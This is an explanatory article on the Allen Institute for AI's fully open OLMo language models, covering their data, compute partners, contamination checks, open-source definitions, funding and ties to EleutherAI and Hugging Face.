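# The Allen Institute for AI and other open model groups: shared computing, code, data and comparisons

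## What "fully open" means and why Ai2 chose it

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014, and much of its money still comes from a foundation created under his instructions. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in March 2026 that it had roughly 200 staff. Ai2 builds tools for science and conservation, as well as language models called OLMo (spelled Olmo from version 3). It publishes far more about those models than most developers do. Other groups that release models use this material, and Ai2 uses theirs.

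A language model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Training sets their values. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. This first stage is called pretraining. It is the most resource-intensive stage, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

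Developers differ a great deal in how much of their work they publish. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, but the training data, and usually the full training code, stay private. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints. The weights are enough to run and modify a model, but it is very hard to work out from them alone how the model came to behave as it does.

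### What came with the first OLMo

Ai2 released the first OLMo models on 1 February 2024, four variants with about 7 billion weights and one with about 1 billion. Each was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. According to the launch post, Ai2's *OLMo* (2024), the release included the weights, the code for training and running the models, the training metrics, the evaluation code, and more than 500 checkpoints per base model, one for every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 also released two post-trained versions of the larger model, with the code for making them. The code, weights and checkpoints are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, including commercially.

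The release wasn't quite complete, since the same post lists "full training logs" as coming soon. In the accompanying paper, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they left out extensive logs of, for example, runs that diverged or failed to learn. Those logs could have helped others avoid the same failures.

The unusual part was the pretraining dataset, Dolma, which holds about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 2.2 trillion of those tokens. Code from GitHub adds 342 billion, Reddit posts 80 billion and scientific papers 57 billion. Wikipedia articles and Project Gutenberg books together add fewer than 9 billion. Ai2 filtered the text by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and published the tools it used. It trained on a 2-trillion-token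 sample in a fixed shuffled order, so an outsider can reconstruct the exact contents of every batch.

### Did the model see the test?

Researchers routinely want to know whether a model saw a particular test question in training, and the extra material helps them find out. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If a question and its answer were in the pretraining text, the model may simply remember them, and the score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination.

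With an open-weight model, a researcher has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it saw a test during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025), researchers suspected that the Qwen2.5 models of the Chinese company Alibaba had seen MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They cut the questions off partway and let the models finish them. Given the first 60% of each question, one Qwen2.5 model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. Qwen2.5 also got remarkably many answers right without having seen the whole question. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, since an outsider can't check Alibaba's training set for the problems. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines another limitation, the false positives and false negatives that partial-prompt tests produce.

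Most cases are less obvious than Qwen's. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared methods that use only a model's replies to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Every method scored about 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Someone who has the weights can also see the probability the model gives to each token, but these signals can be weak for modern models, according to the review of earlier work in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026).

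With OLMo, a researcher can search the training text. Ai2's search engine infini-gram counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in a very large public dataset. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, to find exact matches in few steps even among trillions of tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to build a tool that matches parts of a model's answer to its training text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks up the longest run that also occurs in the training text. It then trims the runs to whole words and discards any that sit inside a longer one. For an answer about Celine Dion, the tool found runs such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

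If researchers find a test question in the training data, they can use the published data order to identify the step at which the model was trained on it. Checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, so researchers can test the model shortly before and shortly after that step to see whether its answer improved.

The search finds only verbatim copies, so a miss is weaker evidence than a hit. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed variables in code snippets and used OLMoTrace to look for the source. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. The search would presumably also miss a paraphrased or translated exam question.

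The maker of an open-weight model can check its own training data, and sometimes it publishes what it finds. Meta reported that Llama 2's pretraining data included test questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Groeneveld and colleagues cite this as one possible reason why a Llama-based model outscored OLMo, but they had to rely on Meta for the information. Open data also help indirectly with closed models, because a method for guessing what a model was trained on needs to be tested on a model whose training data are known. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of this kind on OLMo 2.

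### The other groups, placed by what they release

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a grassroots community, released the Pythia models in 2023 with their training code, data and checkpoints. LLM360, whose models include Amber and CrystalCoder, has aims that Groeneveld and colleagues describe as similar to their own. Most of these groups put their files on Hugging Face's website, where Linåker and colleagues count almost two million models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under its own licence but, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, does not disclose the sources of its training data. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not others, such as Qwen3 Max. DeepSeek, also Chinese, publishes the weights of its V3 series.

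These groups look similar on weights but differ in how open their data and code are. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* scores a model's availability separately, and Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.2 and Olmo 3 all receive a 3, the mark for open weights.

### The Open Source Initiative's line

Meta and others have called open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998 that maintains the standard definition of open source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI. It announced version 1.0 of its definition on 28 October 2024 (Open Source Initiative, 2024). Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer therefore has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to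 build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require developers to release intermediate checkpoints.

A model can be open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard while part of its training text stays private. The developer must describe all the data, including where they came from and how they were selected and filtered. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the developer must share data that anyone may legally redistribute and say where to get data that are public or for sale. Data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, need only a detailed description. Ai2 asks for more. Its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes a fully open base model as one whose training data, code and weights are all public, and gives Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as the examples from outside Ai2.

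While drafting the definition, the Open Source Initiative had volunteers test it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing required components, their legal terms, or both. These results shouldn't carry much weight. The Initiative writes that they "are not certifications of any kind", and it doesn't intend to review individual systems in future. Some reviewers also worked for the organisation that made the model they reviewed. The *Initial Report on Definition Validation* lists three EleutherAI staff among the reviewers of Pythia and two Meta staff among those of Llama 2. Two Google employees reviewed OLMo. Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, first failed for not sharing information about its data, but was later listed as likely to pass if its licence changed.

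The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI does not require developers to release their training data. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written in 2024 during the drafting, supports this choice with the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, which was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement. If open source status depended on a public dataset, Pythia might have lost that status even though the model itself had not changed. The Initiative's critics still wanted the datasets to be required. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant asked how Pythia should now be classified, since its data was still available on file-sharing networks. EleutherAI endorsed the compromise. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) also welcomed the definition,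 but counted data sharing among the questions that remained contentious.

### Ai2's reasons

Groeneveld and colleagues' first argument is that researchers can't properly study a model's abilities, biases and risks without the details of its data and training. They wanted people to be able to study, for instance, how pretraining data affect what a model can do. According to Ai2, by November 2026 outside researchers had used its open artifacts to find unintended model behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where models' reasoning comes from. One of these projects needs the public text more than the models. Ai2 (2026) reported in its August newsletter that Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University uses infini-gram to trace the language of books flagged as AI-written.

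The second reason is reproducibility, where the record is more mixed. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-weight model on two clusters with different makes of chip, the LUMI supercomputer and machines from MosaicML, and got nearly identical results, so the recipe is repeatable, but few outsiders could afford to check. The small models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 are more practical to reproduce. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the suite has five sizes and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. A university group can rerun that, or start from a checkpoint partway through and change one thing.

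Ai2 also wants to spare others repeated work. People who can build on OLMo needn't train their own model from scratch, which saves money and energy. Most of that saving comes with any open-weight model, including Llama, but a fully open release also includes the data, so others don't have to collect and clean it again.

### Objections

In the OLMo paper's ethics statement, Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the models in unintended ways that cause harm. They argue that a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk, because comparable models were already available under very permissive licences, and that openness will also speed up work on preventing harm. They offer no evidence for the second claim. The first holds only while OLMo isn't ahead of other open models, which is still the case. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in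 2026, calls it "far from the frontier in performance" in *Farewell Ai2*, on his site Interconnects. Most misuse requires only the weights, so the objection applies about equally to Llama and Qwen.

Publishing the training text itself raises a more awkward problem, one specific to full openness. Dolma's makers acknowledge that it likely contains toxic language, personal information and copyrighted work, and they know of no method that removes all of it. The Open Source Initiative noted in 2024 that Ai2 had moved Dolma from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, that the dataset seemed to suffer from the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, and that nobody had yet sued. In the open developers' defence, it argued that closed companies have probably trained on the same questionable material but that this is much harder to prove, so the law in effect punishes developers who disclose their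 data. This is a fair complaint about incentives, but it does little for people whose details are in Dolma, because publishing the dataset exposes those details to everyone who downloads it, in addition to their use in training. Those people can at least search Dolma to find out whether they are in it.

Another view is that most users need only the weights. The Open Source Initiative partly shares it, since its volunteers judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than access to the data. Builders' habits also fit this view. In the sample of models behind *Open Source AI Discovery*, the overwhelming majority derive from larger models, most often from Qwen, whose training data are not public. Ai2 replies that many useful changes must be made early, during pretraining or between stages, where the final weights are of little help. That argument applies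 more to researchers and a few ambitious builders than to ordinary users.

Some users want the training data on principle. Nextcloud, a German maker of office software for public bodies, gives its highest ethical rating only to models whose training data is publicly available. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* describes how Nextcloud came to bundle the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, partly because the model is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Marcel Klehr, a Nextcloud engineer, thinks more customers would use AI if the model were fully open "and equally performant". But Lambert wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further behind.

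Ai2 may not get the money it needs to catch up. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Ai2's main funder would probably favour applied projects over building open foundation models in future. The funder's spokesperson said that its strategies were still under development.

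## Where the computing for OLMo came from

Ai2 first planned an OLMo with 70 billion weights, ten times larger than the one it released. It announced the open model in 2023 and expected to release it in early 2024. According to the announcement on LUMI's website, Ai2's partners were the chip maker AMD and CSC, Finland's national computing centre for research. CSC hosts LUMI, a supercomputer that belongs to ten European countries and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European body for supercomputing. LUMI had just gained a section of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and AMD had made all of them.

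The models that Ai2 released in February 2024 had about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. LUMI's notice of the release doesn't mention the plan for a 70-billion-weight model. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-weight model would have taken about ten times as much computing as the 7-billion-weight model to train on the same text.

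### Two clusters with different chips

Ai2 pretrained the 7-billion-weight model twice, on machines from different suppliers. On LUMI it used up to 256 nodes (servers), each with four AMD MI250X modules, for a total of up to 1,024 modules. Each module contains two chips, which software treats as separate GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so the training program had up to 2,048 GPUs available. The other cluster came from MosaicML, which sold tools and computing for training models and was bought by the data company Databricks in 2023. It had 27 nodes, each with eight 40-gigabyte Nvidia A100s, for a total of 216 GPUs.

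Groeneveld and colleagues wanted to check that their code would run on both Nvidia and AMD chips without producing a worse model. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and programmers usually write and tune training code for its hardware first. Code that worked only on Nvidia chips would have been of little use to a public computing centre with AMD machines, such as CSC.

The training run would not have fit in the memory of a single GPU. AdamW, the method Ai2 used to adjust the weights, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages of a 7-billion-weight model fill about 84 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of one of these A100s. Ai2 therefore used FSDP, a feature of the programming library PyTorch, which gives each GPU a slice of the weights and averages to store. When the calculation reaches a layer of the model, the GPUs send one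 another their slices of that layer, and each assembles the whole layer in a shorter 16-bit format. Each GPU works on different passages of text. The GPUs then pool their calculated adjustments in full 32-bit precision, and each updates its own slice. These exchanges require fast links between nodes, and both clusters had links of 800 gigabits per second.

The two runs used the same text in the same shuffled order, but in batches of slightly different sizes. The standard batch was 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 4 million tokens. The paper's table of settings lists 2,160 passages for the 7-billion-weight model, presumably because 2,048 doesn't divide evenly among 216 GPUs, while 2,160 gives each GPU ten passages.

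The two models had near-identical test results by 2 trillion tokens, which is good evidence that the recipe doesn't depend on one maker's chips. This is partly because PyTorch handles much of the difference between AMD and Nvidia hardware, so code that bypasses PyTorch to get more speed from one chip might not transfer as well. Groeneveld and colleagues compare the models' quality but give no training speeds, so readers can't tell from the paper which make of chip would finish sooner or cost less. Their results tables give scores for only one 7-billion-weight model, and they warn that language model tests are very noisy, which could hide a small difference. But Ai2 released weights from both runs, so anyone can test the two models side by side.

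### Energy and carbon

Ai2 estimated the energy used by measuring one node's power draw every 25 milliseconds, averaging it over the whole run and multiplying by the number of nodes. The LUMI run used an estimated 135 megawatt-hours and the MosaicML run 104. The paper gives the total as 239, which rises to about 263 with the 10% that Groeneveld and colleagues assume for cooling and other overheads. These figures don't show which chip is more efficient, because the runs may have differed in length. The paper lists 74 megawatt-hours for Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size.

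The LUMI run used more electricity but had a much smaller carbon footprint, because LUMI runs on hydroelectric power. Ai2 counts the run's emissions as zero, based on the centre's own figures. The MosaicML cluster was in Australia, where an average kilowatt-hour in 2022 produced 0.61 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so that run emitted almost 70 tonnes. Zero is too low for LUMI, since hydroelectric reservoirs also emit greenhouse gases, but even a higher estimate cited in the paper puts the run at only 3.54 tonnes.

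Groeneveld and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out chip manufacturing, debugging, downtime and the trial runs used to choose settings. The figures still give a sense of the original plan's scale. Ten times the LUMI run would be 1,350 megawatt-hours, more than the 1,066 that the paper lists for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights trained on far less text.

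### What each partner contributed

CSC contributed time on LUMI and staff expertise, according to Pekka Manninen, its director of science and technology. He used the project to argue for public supercomputers, which he said play "a vital role in open and transparent AI infrastructure". It is less clear what AMD contributed. Groeneveld and colleagues credit a partnership with AMD and CSC for their use of LUMI and thank people from both organisations for discussions and feedback. They also credit the Kempner Institute at Harvard University with supporting their experiments.

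AMD also stood to benefit. In CSC's announcement, Ian Ferreira, who worked on AI at AMD, said the project would let the company extend its knowledge into generative AI. A public model that turned out equally well when trained on AMD or Nvidia chips also gave AMD useful evidence as it tried to win customers from Nvidia.

MosaicML supplied machines, and its team shared what it had learned about using FSDP. It also built the code base that OLMo's training code started from. The code has probably mattered longest, because Ai2 could keep developing it after the machine time was used up and then publish its own version for others to use.

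Ai2 trained OLMo on MosaicML's machines, with code derived from MosaicML's, but the two were also competitors. MosaicML had released its own open model, MPT-7B, with many details about the mix of training data but without the data themselves. On the eight main tests in the OLMo paper, MPT-7B averaged 69.8% and OLMo's 7-billion-weight model averaged 69.3%.

### From LUMI to Nvidia clusters

For OLMo 2, Ai2 moved to two larger clusters, Jupiter and Augusta, which both used Nvidia's H100 GPU, the successor to the A100. Cirrascale, a cloud computing company, ran Jupiter, and Augusta was on Google Cloud.

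| Cluster | Supplier | Chips | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | CSC, with AMD | up to 1,024 AMD MI250X modules | first OLMo |
| MosaicML | MosaicML (Databricks) | 216 Nvidia A100s | first OLMo |
| Jupiter | Cirrascale | 1,024 Nvidia H100s | OLMo 2 |
| Augusta | Google Cloud | 1,280 Nvidia H100s | OLMo 2 |

Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly three times the A100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that training mostly uses, so Jupiter alone had about 15 times the theoretical peak speed of the MosaicML cluster. The change also meant that Ai2's suppliers were companies instead of a public computing centre. The LUMI experiment had shown that Ai2 could use AMD hardware, but Ai2 used only Nvidia chips for the next model.

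Google now does more for Ai2 than rent it computing. Ai2 (2025) reported in its December newsletter that a partnership begun in April had added its Olmo, Tülu and Molmo models to the catalogue Google Cloud offers customers. (Tülu is Ai2's post-training project, and Molmo models work with images as well as text.) Ai2 and Google Cloud also each put $10 million into cancer research through the Cancer AI Alliance, which Seattle's Fred Hutch Cancer Center leads.

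Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits for time on Google's machines. Ai2 will use the money and credits to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. It plans to add the ocean to the model and publish its training code. None of this pays for Olmo, but it resembles the MosaicML arrangement because Ai2 again gets both computing and a technical starting point from a company that makes its own models.

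### Olmo 3 and the models of 2026

Olmo 3 came out on 20 November 2025. Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the team had wanted to release it in June or July, but then got a "slim chance to train a bigger model" and took it. He thought the result justified the wait. In its technical report, Ai2 estimated that the largest version, with 32 billion weights, used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days. That is almost 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about $2.75 million at $2 an hour, not counting the salaries of the people who designed the model.

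A well-funded nonprofit can afford a few million dollars for a final training run. But the developer also has to pay for the many smaller models it trains first to choose the data and settings, and some large runs fail. The cost rises steeply for more ambitious models because developers usually increase both the size of the model and the amount of text, and the computing needed depends on the two multiplied together.

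Some of Ai2's work in 2026 aims to get more from the same machines. In March, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a model with a changed architecture that Ai2 describes as twice as data-efficient. If a model reaches the same quality with half the tokens, and each token takes about as much arithmetic as before, pretraining needs about half as much computing.

In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned set of training software for large mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many groups of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. They can therefore have far more weights than an ordinary model for the same amount of arithmetic per token. But the cluster still has to store all the experts, and the GPUs have to pass each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, so these models need their own training software. The release suggests that Ai2 wants to train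 larger models, or at least to help others do so.

### The $152 million award

Ai2's largest source of support for open models, after its main funder, is an August 2025 award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia. The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years, together about $30 million a year. The award funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build open AI models for scientific research. Multimodal models work with more than text, for instance with images. Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project.

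The project's new computing cluster came online in May 2026, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. That was about nine months after the award and six months after the release of Olmo 3, so only later models can have benefited from it. Ai2 now has a cluster it can use for several years, which is better than finding a new partner for every model.

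The award also ties Ai2 more closely to Nvidia, which already made the chips in Jupiter and Augusta. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because people who download a model and run it themselves need chips. This doesn't make the support less useful, and Ai2's code remains open to owners of other hardware. But Nvidia has little reason to pay for a second experiment on LUMI, which uses AMD chips, and few others are likely to.

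### The cost argument and the move to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Ali Farhadi was stepping down after two and a half years as chief executive. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. Asked why he couldn't do that at Ai2, Hilf said that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

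At the largest scale Hilf is surely right, since Ai2's whole award from the NSF and Nvidia would be a small part of one such company's annual computing budget. His argument is much weaker against a model like Olmo 3, whose final run cost a few million dollars. Researchers can trace an answer to the training text, or rerun a stage of training with one change, without having the largest model in the world, but they need one good enough to behave like the models people use, and that standard keeps rising. Hilf said that work on Olmo would continue, alongside applied work on climate, conservation and health, and that Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes.

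The funding after that is less certain. Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, used to fund the institute's overall annual budget. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund is moving to supporting individual projects proposed by Ai2, and they connected this change with the departures of researchers who build models. The change could make a model family harder to fund, because Ai2 has to arrange computing and keep specialists employed well before it knows how good the next model will be, while a proposal for a cancer or climate tool can promise a more definite benefit.

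Later in March, Microsoft hired Farhadi and three of his colleagues: Sophie Lebrecht, who had been Ai2's chief operating officer; Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo; and Ranjay Krishna, who had led work on Molmo. By May at least ten former Ai2 people had joined Microsoft, among them Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo. GeekWire said the group included the core of the OLMo effort. They went to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own advanced models so that it depends less on OpenAI. By August Farhadi was leading that team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

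An Ai2 spokesperson spoke of "a small number of departures". The ten who left were a small share of the roughly 200 staff, and only five of them were among the first OLMo paper's 43 authors. But those five included the paper's lead author and a co-leader of the whole project. Soldaini and Lo had also been the first and last authors on the paper about Dolma, the training dataset. Hajishirzi was a co-principal investigator on OMAI, so the departures also affected the project that now supplies Ai2's computing.

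Openness reduces the harm from the departures. Ai2 and everyone else still have the code, data and checkpoints, so the remaining staff can start from a complete record of what worked. The record of failed runs is less complete, and people who have worked through them know things about large-scale training that they may never have written down. Microsoft gained some of that experience, and it has far more computing to apply it to.

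Several senior people stayed. Smith still leads OMAI, and in its August newsletter Ai2 (2026) named Iz Beltagy, the second author of the first OLMo paper, as its Olmo research lead. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, a post he had held in 2022. He has promised longer-term research and open models as well as applied work. In May the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive. Hilf wanted someone with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, but acknowledged that few people have all three.

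## What Ai2 exchanges with EleutherAI, Hugging Face and LLM360

Ai2 needs money or a partner to get chips, but it got some of OLMo's software and training data for free from other open developers. Those developers use Ai2's work in return, and most of this sharing happens without any agreement because the licences already allow it.

### EleutherAI's tools and the Pythia models

The first OLMo split text into tokens with the tokenizer EleutherAI had made for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. A tokenizer of this kind builds its vocabulary by starting from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Ai2 added tokens for masked personal information, which brought the vocabulary to 50,280. It then padded the model's token table to 50,304 rows, a multiple of 128, to make training faster.

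Ai2 also followed the design of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that gives different models the same benchmark questions in the same format. Every 1,000 training steps, Ai2 ran the unfinished OLMo through tests that mirrored the harness's tasks and structure, and used the results to choose between designs and data mixes. Niklas Muennighoff, one of OLMo's authors, had worked on the harness.

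The details of the format affect the scores. For a multiple-choice question, the testing program computes the probability that the model gives to each answer and picks the most probable one. Long answers tend to get lower probabilities because the program multiplies the probabilities of all their tokens. It can correct for this by adjusting for the number of tokens or characters in the answer, or for how likely the answer would be without the question. Ai2 chose a method separately for each test, so readers can compare the models in its paper with one another but shouldn't compare those scores with another paper's.

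EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, showed how useful checkpoints could be. They ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints for each size, and every size trained on the same text in the same order. Ai2 named Pythia and BLOOM, from the international BigScience project, as the most open models before OLMo. Because Pythia's checkpoints were public, Ai2 could compare OLMo with Pythia throughout training as well as at the end.

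On eight tests, Pythia 6.9B averaged 63.0 and the 7-billion-weight OLMo averaged 69.3. The gap was widest on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage (63.8 against 76.4), and narrowest on a set of science questions (91.1 against 93.8). Nathan Lambert noted on Interconnects that Pythia trained on less than half as many tokens as OLMo. Its total was about 300 billion, an eighth of OLMo's 2.46 trillion, so the scores don't show that Ai2 had a better recipe.

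### The Common Pile

By 2025 the borrowing went both ways. The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, had run into copyright trouble, and EleutherAI helped to build a replacement from text that anyone may legally pass on. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the new dataset, which contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books and openly licensed code. Nine of the paper's 27 authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, four gave Hugging Face, and two, Tyler Murray and Luca Soldaini, gave Ai2. Soldaini has since moved to Microsoft.

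The project also relied on work Ai2 had already published. It took the 6.3 million openly licensed papers from peS2o, Ai2's collection of scientific papers. It cleaned most of the text with the software Ai2 had written for Dolma. That software also removed near-duplicates, keeping only one of any two documents that shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. The team tested the finished models using OLMES, Ai2's standard for running benchmarks.

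Kandpal and colleagues point out a weakness in Ai2's own dataset, Dolma. Its licence, ODC-By, covers the collection but not the individual documents, whose copyright stays with their writers. A company that downloads Dolma therefore has permission to use the selection Ai2 made, but not the writers' permission to use the documents themselves. Hugging Face's FineWeb and LLM360's TxT360 have the same licence.

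Training only on licensed text seems to weaken a model very little at the scale of the first OLMo. The team trained a 7-billion-weight model, Comma v0.1-2T, on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with one of the two OLMo models that Ai2 had trained on different chips. Comma was competitive overall and did especially well on coding and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens.

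A developer who wanted to pretrain on as much text as Olmo 3, about 6 trillion tokens, would have to repeat the Common Pile many more times, with diminishing returns. As a reference point, Kandpal and colleagues include Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. The Common Pile is a good answer to the legal objection for small research models, but not yet for models that compete with the best open ones.

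### Olmicro, Ai2's successor to Pythia

Researchers kept using Pythia long after better models appeared, because few other suites offered models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, with many checkpoints. But its largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU and handles only 2,048 tokens at a time, so researchers can't use Pythia to study how models learn abilities it never learned. Ai2 says it designed Olmicro, released in November 2026, to fill this gap.

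Olmicro has five sizes: 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Each goes through the same three stages, starting with pretraining. The second stage uses 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, and the third uses another 100 billion to teach the model to handle inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 saved most of the 1,707 checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. It says the largest model takes about a week to train on 16 machines with eight GPUs each, or roughly 21,500 GPU-hours. Most university groups can't spare that much computing time, but the smaller sizes need far less.

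The design is also more modern. In an ordinary language model, every layer uses attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and keeps a record of them, so memory use grows with the length of the text. In Olmicro, four out of five layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) estimates that, with a 64,000-token input, the largest model needs 1.55 gibibytes to store these records and summaries, compared with 7.50 for a model of the same size that uses attention in every layer. Researchers can therefore study long inputs on a modest GPU. However, findings from Olmicro may not apply to models that use attention in every layer.

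Ai2 also tested whether the small models' scores predict the large model's score. It ran all five models on OlmoBaseEval, its own collection of tests in mathematics, coding, reading and general knowledge. Average scores rose from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. A trend line fitted to the four smaller models came within 0.3 points of the largest model's average.

This matters because the choices developers make on small models also have to suit the large, expensive one. If the trend is reliable, a university group could test a new idea at 275 million weights and have some confidence about how it would perform at 2.7 billion. But Ai2 made only one such prediction, over a tenfold range of sizes, and an average can be predictable even when the individual abilities it combines are not.

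Model sizes are harder to compare in Olmicro than in Pythia because Olmicro's larger models trained on much more text. Pretraining ranged from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so a difference between two sizes may come from the extra weights or from the extra text. Comparing checkpoints that have seen the same number of tokens only partly fixes this, because a small model may be finishing its run when a large one has barely started. Scores often jump towards the end of a run, as the training program adjusts the weights by smaller and smaller amounts. The first OLMo's scores rose sharply on many tests in its last 1,000 steps for this reason.

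Small models can be useful for studying reasoning. oaoage reports that the largest Olmicro's score on the MATH-500 problems rose from 37.4% to 77.3% when Ai2 trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. If researchers suspect that the model memorised the problems, as they did with Qwen2.5, they can search Olmicro's training text for them.

### Hugging Face as host

Releasing everything takes a lot of disk space. An open-weight developer can release only the final weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight. At that rate, the first OLMo's 500 checkpoints need about 7 terabytes, and the Dolma text takes up another 11.5 terabytes. Ai2 keeps nearly all of this on the Hub, Hugging Face's website for models and datasets.

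On 5 August 2026 the two organisations announced a larger arrangement. According to Ai2 (2026), Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes, and exempted its traffic from the Hub's standard rate limits. People can now download the largest datasets and long series of checkpoints at full speed. Users have downloaded Ai2's models and datasets more than 50 million times since spring 2024. Ai2's announcement doesn't include a price for the arrangement.

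Ai2 gives Hugging Face material that brings people to its site. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted more than 900 models and 1,200 datasets from Ai2. One dataset, olmOCR-Bench, tests how well models read scanned documents with tables, handwriting or several columns. Hugging Face's staff chose it as their main benchmark for this task and connected it to the Hub's leaderboards, so users can compare different developers' models in one place.

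Ai2 and Hugging Face also make their software compatible. In spring 2026 Hugging Face added Ai2's robot-control model, MolmoAct 2, to LeRobot, its open-source robotics library, and Ai2 released the training data in LeRobot's format, so a hobbyist with a cheap robot arm can retrain the model without converting anything. Users downloaded the models and data more than 400,000 times in just over three weeks. Hugging Face also added support for Ai2's language model Olmo Hybrid to its widely used Transformers library on 25 February 2026, shortly before Ai2 introduced the model, according to Hugging Face's documentation page, *OLMo Hybrid*.

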